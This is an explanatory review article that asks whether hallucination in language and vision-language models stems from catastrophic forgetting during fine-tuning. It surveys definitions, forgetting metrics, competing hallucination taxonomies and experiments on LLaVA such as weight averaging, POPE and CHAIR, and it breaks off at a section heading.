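# Is hallucination in language and vision-language models linked to catastrophic forgetting?

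## What are hallucination and catastrophic forgetting?

Hallucination and catastrophic forgetting are two faults of large neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model hallucinates when it produces fluent output that is false or that its input does not support. It forgets catastrophically when training on new data makes it lose abilities or knowledge it had before. Researchers have written about forgetting since 1989, but hallucination became a public worry much later, once millions of people began asking chatbots factual questions. Some researchers now propose that the two share a cause, and that models make up some of their answers because they have lost knowledge they once had.

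### What counts as a hallucination

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply only if it had the answer. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

Vision-language models can make false claims about an image. For *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) collected 18,400 answers from five such models and had people mark the faulty parts of the text. One of the models, MiniCPM-V 4.5, was asked in French what the black sheep in a photograph was doing. It answered that the sheep was grazing, with its head visibly bent towards the grass. All three annotators marked the words "black sheep", which had come from the question, as an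 invention, the label for something that is not in the image.

*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucinations as outputs that read as fluent and plausible but are factually wrong or not grounded in the input. This definition covers both language and vision-language models. The fluency makes the errors hard for readers to notice. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hallucinations from vague answers ("the capital of a European country", when the question was about France) and from answers that decline to inform ("Sorry, I don't know").

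### How a model is made

A language model is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. To write an answer, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the formula again.

Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, and predicts the next token at each position. The loss for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The training software then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The model learns facts as a by-product. Text about France often has "Paris" after "the capital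 of France is", so training adjusts the weights to make "Paris" more probable there. The model has no separate table of capitals that a programmer could look up or protect.

A pretrained model is trained to continue text, not to answer questions. Developers therefore use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further on example inputs paired with the desired outputs. SFT is usually called instruction tuning when the inputs are instructions and the outputs are good responses to them. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, for instance from human ratings of the model's answers. All of these later stages change the weights that store what the model learned in pretraining, so each stage can cause forgetting.

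A vision-language model adds two parts to a language model. An image encoder, itself a pretrained network, turns a picture into a list of vectors, roughly one for each patch of the image. A connector (also called a projector, adapter or merger) then converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for its tokens. The language model processes the converted patches and the words of the question as a single sequence. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, an early and influential model whose connector was one matrix multiplication. Later connectors do a little more. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the connector in Alibaba's Qwen3-VL as a small two-layer network that also combines each square of four neighbouring patches into one token.

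The parts differ greatly in size. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, used a connector of 50 million parameters to join an encoder of about 400 million to a language model of 743 billion. They trained only the connector and froze the other two parts, leaving their weights unchanged. A frozen language model cannot lose anything from its weights, but its behaviour can still change when the input includes images. Training the connector on answers that skipped the reasoning step suppressed the language model's reasoning until a further round of training restored it.

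Most developers train the language model along with the other parts instead of freezing it. *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) describes how LLaVA's developers first trained only the connector, then trained the connector and the language model together. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the second stage of training for Qwen 2.5 VL updates the vision encoder, the connector and the language model together. Training such a model on images therefore changes the same weights that store its knowledge of language and the world.

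### Forgetting, from 1989 onwards

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen first described catastrophic forgetting in 1989. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts their experiment, in which they taught a small network simple addition. They first trained it on the 17 "ones" sums (1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got all of them right. They then trained it on the 17 "twos" sums and kept testing it on the ones. Accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, and to 1% after ten. By the fifteenth round, the network got none of them right.

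McCloskey and Cohen compared the network with volunteers in a 1959 study, who learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then had to learn new adjectives for the same syllables. The volunteers' memory of the first list faded gradually, and the network's forgetting was called "catastrophic" because of this contrast. The term now also covers milder forgetting. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses it whenever training on new data reduces performance on earlier data or tasks, and in today's language models the loss is often partial.

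Catastrophic forgetting happens because training on a new task, B, changes weights that the old task, A, also uses. Each training step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L_B(θ), where L_B is the loss on B, the gradient ∇L_B points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and η is a small step size. The update doesn't include A's loss, L_A, but to a first approximation it changes L_A by −η times the dot product of the two gradients, ∇L_A · ∇L_B. A step on B therefore improves A if the gradients point in broadly the same direction and makes A worse if they point in opposite directions. Right after training on A, ∇L_A is close to zero, so the first steps on B do little harm, but the damage builds up as the weights move away from values that work well for A.

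A network with two weights can show catastrophic forgetting. Let its output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A is to output 2 for the input (1, 1), which the weights (1, 1) do. Task B is to output 3 for the input (1, 0). Starting from the weights (1, 1), gradient descent on B alone raises w₁ to 3 but leaves w₂ unchanged, because x₂ is zero and w₂ has no effect on the error. The network now gets B right, but it outputs 4 instead of 2 for the input (1, 1). The weights (3, −1) would satisfy both tasks, and training alternately on A and B leads to them.

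The same holds for real networks. In *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) point out that a network which loses its first task in sequential training can learn both tasks when the examples alternate, so lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting. They also recall that Geoffrey Hinton and co-workers guessed in 1986 that forgetting would be mild because the many small weight changes might mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks, but they don't. French, like McCloskey and Cohen, attributes forgetting to the shared weights that make networks useful. Sharing weights lets a network generalise from one case to another, but it also lets a new case disturb an old one.

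Freezing a model's weights would prevent all forgetting, but it would also stop the model from learning anything new. Researchers call the ability to keep old knowledge "stability" and the ability to acquire new knowledge "plasticity". Much of the work on continual learning (training a model on a sequence of tasks or datasets) aims to improve one without reducing the other.

### How researchers score forgetting

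Forgetting is usually measured as the drop in a model's accuracy on an earlier task after it learns a later one. If a model answers 80% of the test questions for task A correctly just after learning A, and 50% after then learning task B, its forgetting score is 30 percentage points.

For more than two tasks, *Continual Learning for Generative AI* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines forgetting on a task as the model's best earlier accuracy on it minus its current accuracy. The overall forgetting measure averages this over all earlier tasks. A related measure, backward transfer, is the current accuracy minus the accuracy just after learning the task, so losses are negative. In the 80-to-50 example, it is −30 points. The two measures differ in size when later training first improves accuracy on a task and then reduces it. If accuracy on A rises from 80% to 84% after training on B, then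 falls to 70% after a third task, forgetting is 14 points and backward transfer is −10.

Average accuracy alone can hide whether a model has forgotten an old task or failed to learn a new one. Van de Ven and colleagues note that a model scoring 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as a model scoring 100% on the first and 0% on the second, though the former has completely forgotten the first task and the latter has learned nothing new.

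The subtraction also shows only the net change. A net loss of 30 points may combine 35 points lost on questions the model used to answer correctly with 5 points gained on questions it used to get wrong. And because it counts only right answers, it doesn't show what the model produces in place of the ones it has lost.

### Methods against forgetting

Perhaps the most common remedy is replay, which mixes some of the old training data, or synthetic data resembling it, into the new data. This approximates the alternating training that works well in small networks. Replay is often difficult with a large language model because whoever fine-tunes it does not have the original data.

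Weight penalties leave the training data unchanged and add a term to the loss that grows as the weights move from their old values. The best-known example, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), penalizes changes more heavily for the weights that mattered most to the old task. It estimates their importance with the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight.

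Distillation instead penalizes differences between the model's output probabilities and those of a reference model. The weights can change freely as long as the outputs stay close. In self-distillation, as the term is used here for fine-tuning, the reference is a frozen earlier copy of the same model.

Freezing is cruder. The developer picks some of the weights, for example whole types of layer, and does not update them at all.

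Low-rank adapters (LoRA) freeze a model's original weights and train a small addition to them. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA might train two thin matrices with 65,536 numbers in total and add their product to the original matrix. The original weights don't change, but the model runs with the addition, so its answers can still get worse.

After training, weight averaging combines each weight in the new model with the corresponding weight in the old one, for example 70% of the new plus 30% of the old, in the hope of keeping most of what both models could do.

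### The proposal

Suppose task A in the example above was a set of 100 factual questions. The model used to get 80 right and now gets 50, so it now fails at least 30 questions that it used to answer correctly. If it replies "I don't know" to those questions, it has forgotten without hallucinating. If it instead gives the wrong city or year as confidently as before, each of those replies is also a hallucination.

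When language models don't know an answer, they are much more likely to guess than to say so. Kalai and colleagues attribute this largely to how developers grade them. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Developers who tune their models to do well on these benchmarks end up with models that guess.

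The proposal is that some hallucinations result from forgetting, because a model that always answers will give a wrong answer when it has lost the right one. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) make this case most directly in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They use the term factual forgetting for damage that fine-tuning does to facts the model learned in pretraining. In their study, a hallucination is a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. Every hallucination they count is therefore a case of forgetting by definition, and it remains open what share of all hallucinations these errors make up. They exclude hallucinations that come from gaps in pretraining, where the model never learned the fact, and those that arise only while the model is generating its answer.

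## What separates external from internal hallucination, and which could forgetting cause?

An external hallucination contradicts or goes beyond the input the model was given, such as an image or a document. An internal hallucination is a false claim about the world, made when the model has only the knowledge in its weights. Kaplan and colleagues study the internal kind, using questions that a model must answer from memory. The black sheep that MiniCPM-V 4.5 described was an external hallucination, and the birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai were internal ones. Forgetting could cause some hallucinations of either kind, but both also occur without it.

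The same question can lead to either kind of hallucination. Suppose we show a model a photograph of the Eiffel Tower and ask when the tower opened. If the model answers that this is Blackpool Tower, which opened in 1894, the hallucination is external, because the date is right for Blackpool and the only mistake is in reading the picture. If it recognises the Eiffel Tower but says that it opened in 1899, ten years too late, the hallucination is internal, because nothing in the photograph shows the date. Asking when the Eiffel Tower opened, without the photograph, would help to show which step had failed.

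### Where the labels come from

Researchers use the words "external" and "internal" loosely, and the pair does not seem to come from research on forgetting. *Classification and solution of large language model hallucination* (2025), a review from Tongji University, calls a hallucination internal if it contradicts objective facts, and external if it is logically inconsistent with the prompt or the conversation. These definitions mostly agree with the ones above, but they can differ when a model repeats an error from a document, such as the wrong year for a battle. That answer is internal under the review's definition because it contradicts the facts. Under the definitions above, it is neither internal, because the model had more than its weights to draw on, nor external, because it agrees with the document. The narrower definition of internal suits the question of forgetting better, since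 an error copied from a document is no sign that the model has lost anything.

The review also recommends SFT as a remedy for internal hallucinations, whereas Kaplan and colleagues treat SFT as a cause. Both can be right, because the same training can improve a model's answers to some questions and worsen its answers to others.

Papers that connect hallucination with forgetting use terms other than "external" and "internal". In *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023) sorted the hallucinations they saw into "intrinsic" and "extrinsic". In *Large Continual Instruction Assistant*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use only the general term "hallucinations" when they report that a method against forgetting also suppressed them.

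### Intrinsic, extrinsic, faithful and factual

"Intrinsic" usually means something close to the opposite of "internal", although the words look like synonyms. *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, credits the intrinsic/extrinsic pair to a 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) gives the conventional definition, in which an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the input and an extrinsic one cannot be verified from it. Suppose a model summarises an article which says that a bridge opened in 1932. Giving the year as 1923 is an intrinsic hallucination. Adding that the bridge cost two million pounds, when the article never mentions the cost, is an extrinsic one. The figure could still be correct, and *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) notes that extrinsic hallucinations often contain accurate information from outside the source. Both errors are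 external in the sense used above, because both concern what the article supports.

The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" fit summarisation and translation well, since the model always has a source. They fit a chatbot less well, because a user who asks for someone's birthday supplies no source. *HalluLens* therefore redefines extrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the training data, while intrinsic hallucination remains output that is inconsistent with the input. With these definitions, "intrinsic" roughly matches "external", and "extrinsic" matches "internal".

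Other authors use "intrinsic" for faults inside the model. *Unmasking Hallucinations* (2026) defines intrinsic hallucinations as errors from a mismatch between the model's learned representations and factual data. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) mixes the two senses by defining intrinsic hallucinations as contradictions of the input but attributing them partly to limits of the model's internal knowledge. "Internal" is ambiguous too, because Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, propose that all hallucination is inaccurate "internal" modelling of the world, which would include both a forgotten date and a misread photograph.

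A second established pair of terms is closer to the distinction between external and internal hallucination. Huang and colleagues, in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), divide hallucinations into failures of faithfulness and factuality. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) applies this division to vision-language models, where a faithfulness hallucination is inconsistent with the image and a factuality hallucination is inconsistent with established world knowledge.

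| Work | Name for a false claim about the input | Name for a false answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
| *Classification and solution of large language model hallucination* | External | Internal |
| *Hallucination is Inevitable* (conventional pair) | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
| *HalluLens* | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
| *Unmasking Hallucinations* | No clear match | Intrinsic, if the model's representations are at fault |
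| *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* | Faithfulness | Factuality |

Faithfulness is broader than the table suggests, because it also covers answers that contradict themselves or ignore the user's instructions. In an example from *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a user asks for a one-sentence summary and the model writes a whole paragraph. That response is unfaithful even if everything in it is true and supported by the source.

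The link between hallucination and forgetting looks stronger if answers that ignore instructions count as hallucinations. Fine-tuning can damage a vision-language model's ability to follow instructions as well as its understanding of images, according to work cited in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026). If researchers count every ignored instruction as a hallucination, a model that forgets how to follow instructions will hallucinate more by definition. Qiao and colleagues do count ignored instructions, since their example of a hallucination that disappeared as forgetting fell is an answer that had not followed the instruction. But a model that answers a multiple-choice question with the right word instead of the requested letter has not stated a falsehood. Its answer is neither an external nor an internal hallucination, and it should not count as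 evidence that forgetting makes models invent things.

### Forgetting as a category of its own

All these schemes compare an answer with a reference, such as the input, the training data or real-world facts. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points out that they therefore classify the text. They do not record how the model came to produce it. Two models might both give the wrong birthplace for a chemist, one because it never learned the right answer and the other because fine-tuning damaged what it had learned. Both answers would be factuality hallucinations, but only the second would involve forgetting.

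*LightHouse*, an early survey (Wang, 2024), divides hallucinations into conflicts in a model's intrinsic knowledge, conflicts that arise when a model combines images or sound with text, and "Factual Conflict in Information Forgetting and Updating". Wang says the last type arises mainly when a model fails to retain facts it had acquired and cannot take in new ones.

A model that has lost an old fact was not stable enough. A model that still names last year's champion because its training data ends too early has the opposite problem, since it has kept an old fact too long and forgotten nothing. Wang's example for vision-language models fits neither description. The model is shown an image containing the text "Barack Hussein Obama II" and asked a question whose correct answer is Joe Biden, but it answers with the name in the image. The image misled the model, and nothing in the example suggests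 that it had lost the fact about Biden.

Wang does cite a real case of forgetting elsewhere in the survey. Zhai and colleagues found that vision-language models began to hallucinate as fine-tuning continued. But the category also covers outdated knowledge and misleading images, so counting its hallucinations would not show how many are due to forgetting.

In *Review of Hallucination Understanding in Large Language and Vision Models*, Ho, Liang and Tao (2025) link hallucinations to mechanisms at different points in a model's lifecycle. They conclude that hallucinations often stem from predictable patterns in the data and from inherited biases, neither of which requires a model to forget anything.

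### Sorting hallucinations by the model's history

If forgetting during a further round of training causes a hallucination, the error should be absent before that round and present afterwards. A method that prevents forgetting during that round should also prevent the error. The table applies these two tests to five possible histories of a hallucination.

| What happened | Kind | Example | Does it appear only after further training? | Should countermeasures against forgetting remove it? |
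|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact | Internal | The model gives an extinction date for an animal that never existed | No | No |
| The model learned the fact, and later training overwrote it | Internal | Marie Curie's birthplace changes from Warsaw to Paris after fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
| The fact is stored, but the model does not recall it | Internal | The model gives the wrong birthplace, but the right one when the question is reworded | Sometimes | Only if further training caused the recall failure |
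| The model misread the input because a perceptual skill decayed | External | After fine-tuning, the model says that a man who is ironing is washing clothes | Yes | Yes |
| The model misread the input although no skill decayed | External | The model sees a keyboard and reports a mouse that is not there | No | No |

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* gives "The Parisian Tiger was hunted to extinction in 1885" as an example of a fabrication. There was never a fact about this animal for a model to learn, so there was none to forget. A model also can't forget real but obscure facts that pretraining failed to teach it, and protecting its old knowledge during fine-tuning cannot supply them.

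Forgetting could also make a model hallucinate facts it never learned. A developer might train a model to say "I don't know" when asked about unfamiliar people, and later training might make it forget to do so. The model would then start inventing birthdays that it used to decline to give. These hallucinations would appear only after the further training, and a countermeasure against forgetting might well prevent them. The table's answers for facts never learned therefore apply only if the model is still as willing to decline as it was before.

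#### Overwritten or not recalled?

An ordinary test cannot distinguish a fact that fine-tuning has overwritten from one that it has made harder to recall. In both cases, the model answered correctly before fine-tuning and answers wrongly afterward. The term "factual forgetting" covers both because it describes only the model's answers, not what its weights still contain.

Changing the question can help to tell them apart. In *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yang and colleagues describe models that did worse on earlier tasks because the instructions no longer activated the right abilities. They restored performance by giving the model part of a correct line of reasoning, and also by adding a meaningless suffix to the instruction. Success with the suffix shows more clearly that the ability was still there, because a meaningless string contains no information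 about the answer, whereas part of a correct argument might give some of it away. Their result concerns abilities on whole tasks, however, and a single date or name might behave differently.

Recall can also fail in a model that has had no further training. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) argues that most modern language models have trained on the whole of Wikipedia, so they should be able to answer any factual question about its contents. The paper treats a wrong answer as a failure to recognise or retrieve knowledge the model ostensibly has. This assumes that a model learns everything in its training data, which is doubtful for a fact that appears only once or twice. A wrong answer about such a fact may be a recall failure, or the model may never have learned it. There is no reason to attribute the error to forgetting unless the model once answered correctly.

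#### Misreading the input

Qiao and colleagues fine-tuned the vision-language model LLaVA on one image dataset after another, then asked it about a photograph of a man ironing on the back of a taxi in city traffic. After ordinary fine-tuning with low-rank adapters, the model answered that the man was holding a clothesline and washing clothes. After fine-tuning with their own method, which keeps averaging the new weights with older ones, it correctly answered that he was ironing.

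This is what we would expect if ordinary fine-tuning had eroded a skill that the countermeasure preserved, but Qiao and colleagues don't show how LLaVA answered before fine-tuning. If the original model also described a man washing clothes, ordinary fine-tuning did not cause the error, and their method taught the model something instead of preserving it. The example is also a single photograph, chosen to illustrate their method.

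Another example from Qiao and colleagues shows forgetting without a hallucination. They gave both models a sketch of a joke website and asked for working code. The model with ordinary fine-tuning apologised, said it could not create an interactive website, and offered a joke about a maths book. The other model wrote the code. Qiao and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning had made the first model forget how to write it, and if they are right, the model's apology was accurate.

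Many misreadings don't require forgetting, because they come from something the model learned and still retains. According to *HaloQuest* (2024), models learn which objects tend to appear together, so a keyboard in a picture can bias them towards reporting a mouse or a monitor. The wording of a question may similarly mislead a model. In an example from *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), a model shown a picture of three birds answers "Yes" when asked whether there is a cat.

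Some external hallucinations result from retained knowledge rather than forgetting. According to *The Map of Misbelief*, a model must follow a document even when it conflicts with real-world facts, and hallucinates if it does not. Suppose a novel makes Lyon the capital of France. If a reader asks which city is the capital in the novel and the model answers "Paris", it is wrong because it remembers the real capital. Protecting the model's old knowledge better would not correct this error and could make it more common.

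#### What the two tests can establish

An error that passes both tests may still have a cause other than forgetting. Fine-tuning can teach a model to write longer answers, which contain more claims and so more chances to be wrong. It can also teach a model to guess. These hallucinations appear only after further training, even though the model has lost no facts. Countermeasures to forgetting, such as self-distillation or freezing weights, might also prevent them, because these methods limit many kinds of change to the model's behaviour, not only harmful ones.

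It helps to test a countermeasure both on questions the model answered correctly before fine-tuning and on questions it could never answer. If the countermeasure keeps the first set's answers correct but makes no difference to the second set, it is probably preserving facts. If it also makes the model invent fewer answers in the second set, it must be doing something else too, perhaps preserving the habit of declining to answer.

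The choice of the "before" model also matters. If a released chatbot already produced a hallucination before someone fine-tuned it, the fine-tuning did not cause it, but an earlier round of training might have. To rule out forgetting altogether, a researcher would have to test the copies of the model saved between training stages, which developers often keep private. Even with these copies, the comparison is difficult because a model fresh from pretraining may have stored a fact and still fail to give it when asked directly.

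## What do experiments on vision-language models show?

Later authors credit *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhai et al., 2023) with linking hallucination to forgetting in vision-language models, but that study measured how well models classify images and did not score hallucination. A few newer experiments scored hallucination before and after further training. In most of them, ordinary fine-tuning increased hallucination, and training methods that caused less forgetting increased it less. But hallucination does not track forgetting closely, since some models forgot a great deal while their hallucination scores barely changed.

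### Vision-language models as image classifiers

Zhai and colleagues' test, EMT (Evaluating MulTimodality), gives the model a picture from a standard classification dataset and a list of possible labels, with an instruction to choose exactly one. GPT-3.5 then checks whether the reply matches the correct label. The pictures come from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes, such as airplane and frog), and CIFAR-100 and miniImagenet, which have 100 classes each.

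Zhai and colleagues first tested four existing systems (LLaVA, Otter, InstructBLIP and LENS) and compared each with its own image encoder working alone. LLaVA with 7 billion parameters scored 56.7% on CIFAR-10 and 14.1% on miniImagenet, while its encoder scored 95.4% and 78.9%. They call this gap catastrophic forgetting, but it isn't a before-and-after comparison. LLaVA's developers froze the encoder, so it cannot have lost anything. LENS did worst, with 0.03% on CIFAR-100, but it uses a frozen language model and its developers did no fine-tuning on images, so its low score must have another cause.

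Their second experiment is a proper test of forgetting. They fine-tuned LLaVA on one dataset for three epochs (complete passes through the data), then tested it on all four. In one version they trained only the connector, and in the other they also trained the language model, using low-rank adapters. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Fine-tuned on | Parts trained | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImagenet |
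|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original LLaVA) | None | 57.0 | 56.7 | 34.5 | 14.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Connector | 17.1 | 92.2 | 36.2 | 30.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Connector and language model | 2.8 | 94.6 | 3.1 | 17.9 |
| MNIST | Connector | 98.0 | 9.3 | 10.0 | 6.1 |
| MNIST | Connector and language model | 99.7 | 7.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

Training both the connector and the language model usually did more damage than training the connector alone. A little connector training could improve accuracy on other datasets. After one epoch of training on CIFAR-100, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 56.7% to 64.5%, but it fell to 52.3% after the second epoch and 31.5% after the third. Zhai and colleagues think the early gain came from a better match between image and text features, and the later loss from overfitting.

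### What the wrong answers looked like

Zhai and colleagues sort the failures of the four existing systems into incorrect predictions, intrinsic hallucinations and extrinsic hallucinations. Their example of an incorrect prediction is LLaVA identifying a handwritten 0 as an 8. For intrinsic hallucination, they cite LENS, which listed most of the labels when prompted for one. For extrinsic hallucination, they cite InstructBLIP, which answered "a picture of a fish in a tank" when the label was "aquarium fish". Only LLaVA's error is clearly an external hallucination as defined earlier. LENS failed to follow an instruction, and InstructBLIP's answer may well be true.

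The fine-tuned models made false claims about pictures, using the vocabulary of their new training data. After training on MNIST, LLaVA responded to a photograph of an airplane with "The airplane is 8." After training on miniImagenet, it called an airplane an aircraft carrier, a cat a black-footed ferret and a frog a rhinoceros beetle, although the prompt offered "airplane", "cat" and "frog" as choices. The original LLaVA also made false claims, and called one airplane a frog.

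Other answers used labels from the fine-tuning data but were not false. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which has a "dog" class but no breeds, LLaVA answered "dog" for 95% of the French bulldogs and 98% of the Tibetan mastiffs in miniImagenet. Zhai and colleagues class these answers as hallucinations, although "dog" is a correct but less specific label for both breeds. They also take them as evidence that the model retains visual information after fine-tuning, because it picks classes that look similar to the correct one.

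The measured loss depends heavily on which model marks the answers. Zhai and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with CLIP, a model that turns text and images into comparable vectors, and matched each reply to the label with the nearest text vector. Training the connector and language model on MNIST cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 56.7% to 7.0% when GPT-3.5 marked the answers, but only from 68.1% to 62% when CLIP did. GPT-3.5 marks "The airplane is 8." wrong, whereas CLIP matches it to "airplane". So the model could often still recognise the object, but had learned to add a digit.

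Some drops in accuracy remain even with better grading. When CLIP was used to grade the answers, training on CIFAR-10 cut accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 44.9% to 6.1%. Some of that loss may come from vocabulary, because a model that has learned to answer with ten class names will do badly on a test with 100 classes.

Zhai and colleagues state that fine-tuning causes hallucinations, and that hallucination is one of the major factors behind the drop in accuracy they call forgetting. Their abstract describes models that "begin to hallucinate, resulting in a significant loss of generalizability". They do not claim the reverse, that a model hallucinates because it has lost knowledge, and they leave measuring hallucination to future work.

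### Averaging old weights with new ones

Qiao and colleagues cite Zhai and colleagues for the view that hallucination is related to forgetting, and they report that their own method reduces both. The method keeps two sets of trainable weights. Ordinary gradient descent updates the first set, θ. The second set, θ*, is a running average of the first, and it is the set the finished model uses. After step t,

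θ*ₜ = βₜ θ*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − βₜ) θₜ.

If β is 0.99, the averaged weights move 1% of the way towards the new weights at each step. Raising β increases stability but reduces plasticity. Qiao and colleagues argue that no fixed value suits a sequence of very different datasets, so they recalculate β during training.

They start from two ideal conditions. The averaged weights should have the same loss on the new data as the newly trained weights, and they should not move from their previous values. Both can hardly hold at once, so the method minimises the sum of the two departures. For a single weight, approximating the loss by a quadratic curve gives

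βₜ = (L′(θₜ) + 1) / ((θₜ − θ*ₜ₋₁) L″(θₜ)),

where L′ is the slope of the loss and L″ its curvature. Curvature is too expensive to compute for a large model. The method therefore estimates it from the change in slope between two steps, uses one β for each layer, and falls back on 0.99 when the result is not between 0 and 1. The derivation adds a change in loss to a change in weights as though they were in the same units, so the case for the method rests on its results more than on the formula.

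A second component keeps dissimilar tasks in separate adapters. Before training on a new dataset, the method compares the wording of the dataset's instructions with the wording used in earlier datasets. If the wording is similar, training continues with the adapter weights from the earlier task. Otherwise, the new dataset gets its own adapter. The method ends up with about half as many adapters as tasks.

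Qiao and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters on eight datasets in turn. These covered science questions, reading text in images, object classification, general questions about photographs, locating objects, and questions about book covers. They added the components one at a time:

| Method | Forgetting (points) | Average final accuracy (%) | Average accuracy just after learning each task (%) |
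|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary low-rank adapters | 37.29 | 28.74 | 61.36 |
| Averaging with β fixed at 0.99 | 16.24 | 48.09 | 62.30 |
| Averaging with adaptive β | 7.04 | 55.33 | 61.49 |
| Adaptive β and separate adapters | 1.93 | 64.64 | 66.33 |

Forgetting fell by 35 points, 21 of which came from simple averaging with a fixed β. The last column barely changes in the first three rows, so averaging preserved performance on old tasks without making the model much worse at learning new ones. The largest gain was on ImageNet, the classification dataset, where final accuracy rose from 10% to 97%.

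### Did the method also suppress hallucination?

Qiao and colleagues say they were surprised to find that their method suppressed hallucinations. Their evidence is three test questions and four dialogues, all of which they chose themselves, and they give no hallucination rate for either model. Two of the dialogues are the ones about the man ironing on a taxi and the joke website. Of these two, only the taxi dialogue involves a hallucination.

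In a third dialogue, a user shows the models a picture of what is in a fridge and asks for a fruit salad recipe. The baseline's recipe includes raspberries, grapes and cantaloupe, and Qiao and colleagues mark items in its answers as hallucinations because they are not in the picture. But a recipe may reasonably include ingredients the user still has to buy. The new method's recipe is presented as using what is in the fridge. It includes optional carrots and milk to pour over the fruit and, like the baseline's recipe, calls for lemon juice and sugar.

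The fourth dialogue concerns a picture of Elon Musk with a dog. The baseline's answer has him holding a puppy, and the new method's answer identifies the puppy as a Shiba Inu. Both answers could be true, so the example shows a difference in detail. Qiao and colleagues believe the model learned this skill from the new datasets. If so, the improvement came from new learning, and protection against forgetting matters only because it preserved the skill through later training. They also note that their model's answers are more concise, which alone could reduce false claims.

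One of the three test questions suggests that less forgetting does not always mean less hallucination. Qiao and colleagues also tested Model Tailor, a rival method for reducing forgetting, which cut forgetting on the eight datasets from 37.29 to 14.03 points. On an ImageNet picture, Model Tailor's answer contained a hallucination, whereas ordinary fine-tuning produced an answer that was too general. This single picture proves little, as do the individual pictures that favour the new method.

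Even a proper score would be hard to interpret because the two models differ in other ways. One averages 65% on the eight tasks and the other 29%, and a model that makes fewer mistakes overall will usually hallucinate less too. The new method also chooses an adapter to match the wording of each question, so in the dialogues it may have used one that never trained on some of the datasets that had altered the baseline. A fairer test would use averaging alone, score a large set of descriptions for invented objects, and include the original LLaVA for comparison.

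### POPE and CHAIR

POPE, one of two widely used ways to score invented objects, uses yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" Half of the questions are about objects in the image and half are about absent objects (*Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, 2026), so a model that guesses gets about 50%. *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (2026) lists three settings, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen. The random setting picks them at random, the popular setting uses objects that are common across the dataset, and the adversarial setting uses objects that often appear alongside something in the picture, such as a mouse when the picture shows a keyboard.

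CHAIR scores free descriptions by comparing the objects a caption mentions with those in the image, according to *Beyond Task Performance* (2023). Suppose a model writes ten one-sentence captions that mention 50 objects, five of which are not in the pictures. The instance-level score is 5/50, or 10%. If the five invented objects are spread over four captions, the sentence-level score is 4/10, or 40%. Lower scores mean less hallucination. *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* reports an instance-level score of 10.0% for LLaVA-1.5, even with a method designed to reduce hallucination.

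POPE is easier to score, but its accuracy has two weaknesses as a measure of hallucination. It penalizes a model equally for missing a dog that is in the image and for reporting one that isn't. A model that stops answering "yes" or "no" will also score badly, whether or not it hallucinates objects.

### POPE scores after seven datasets in a row

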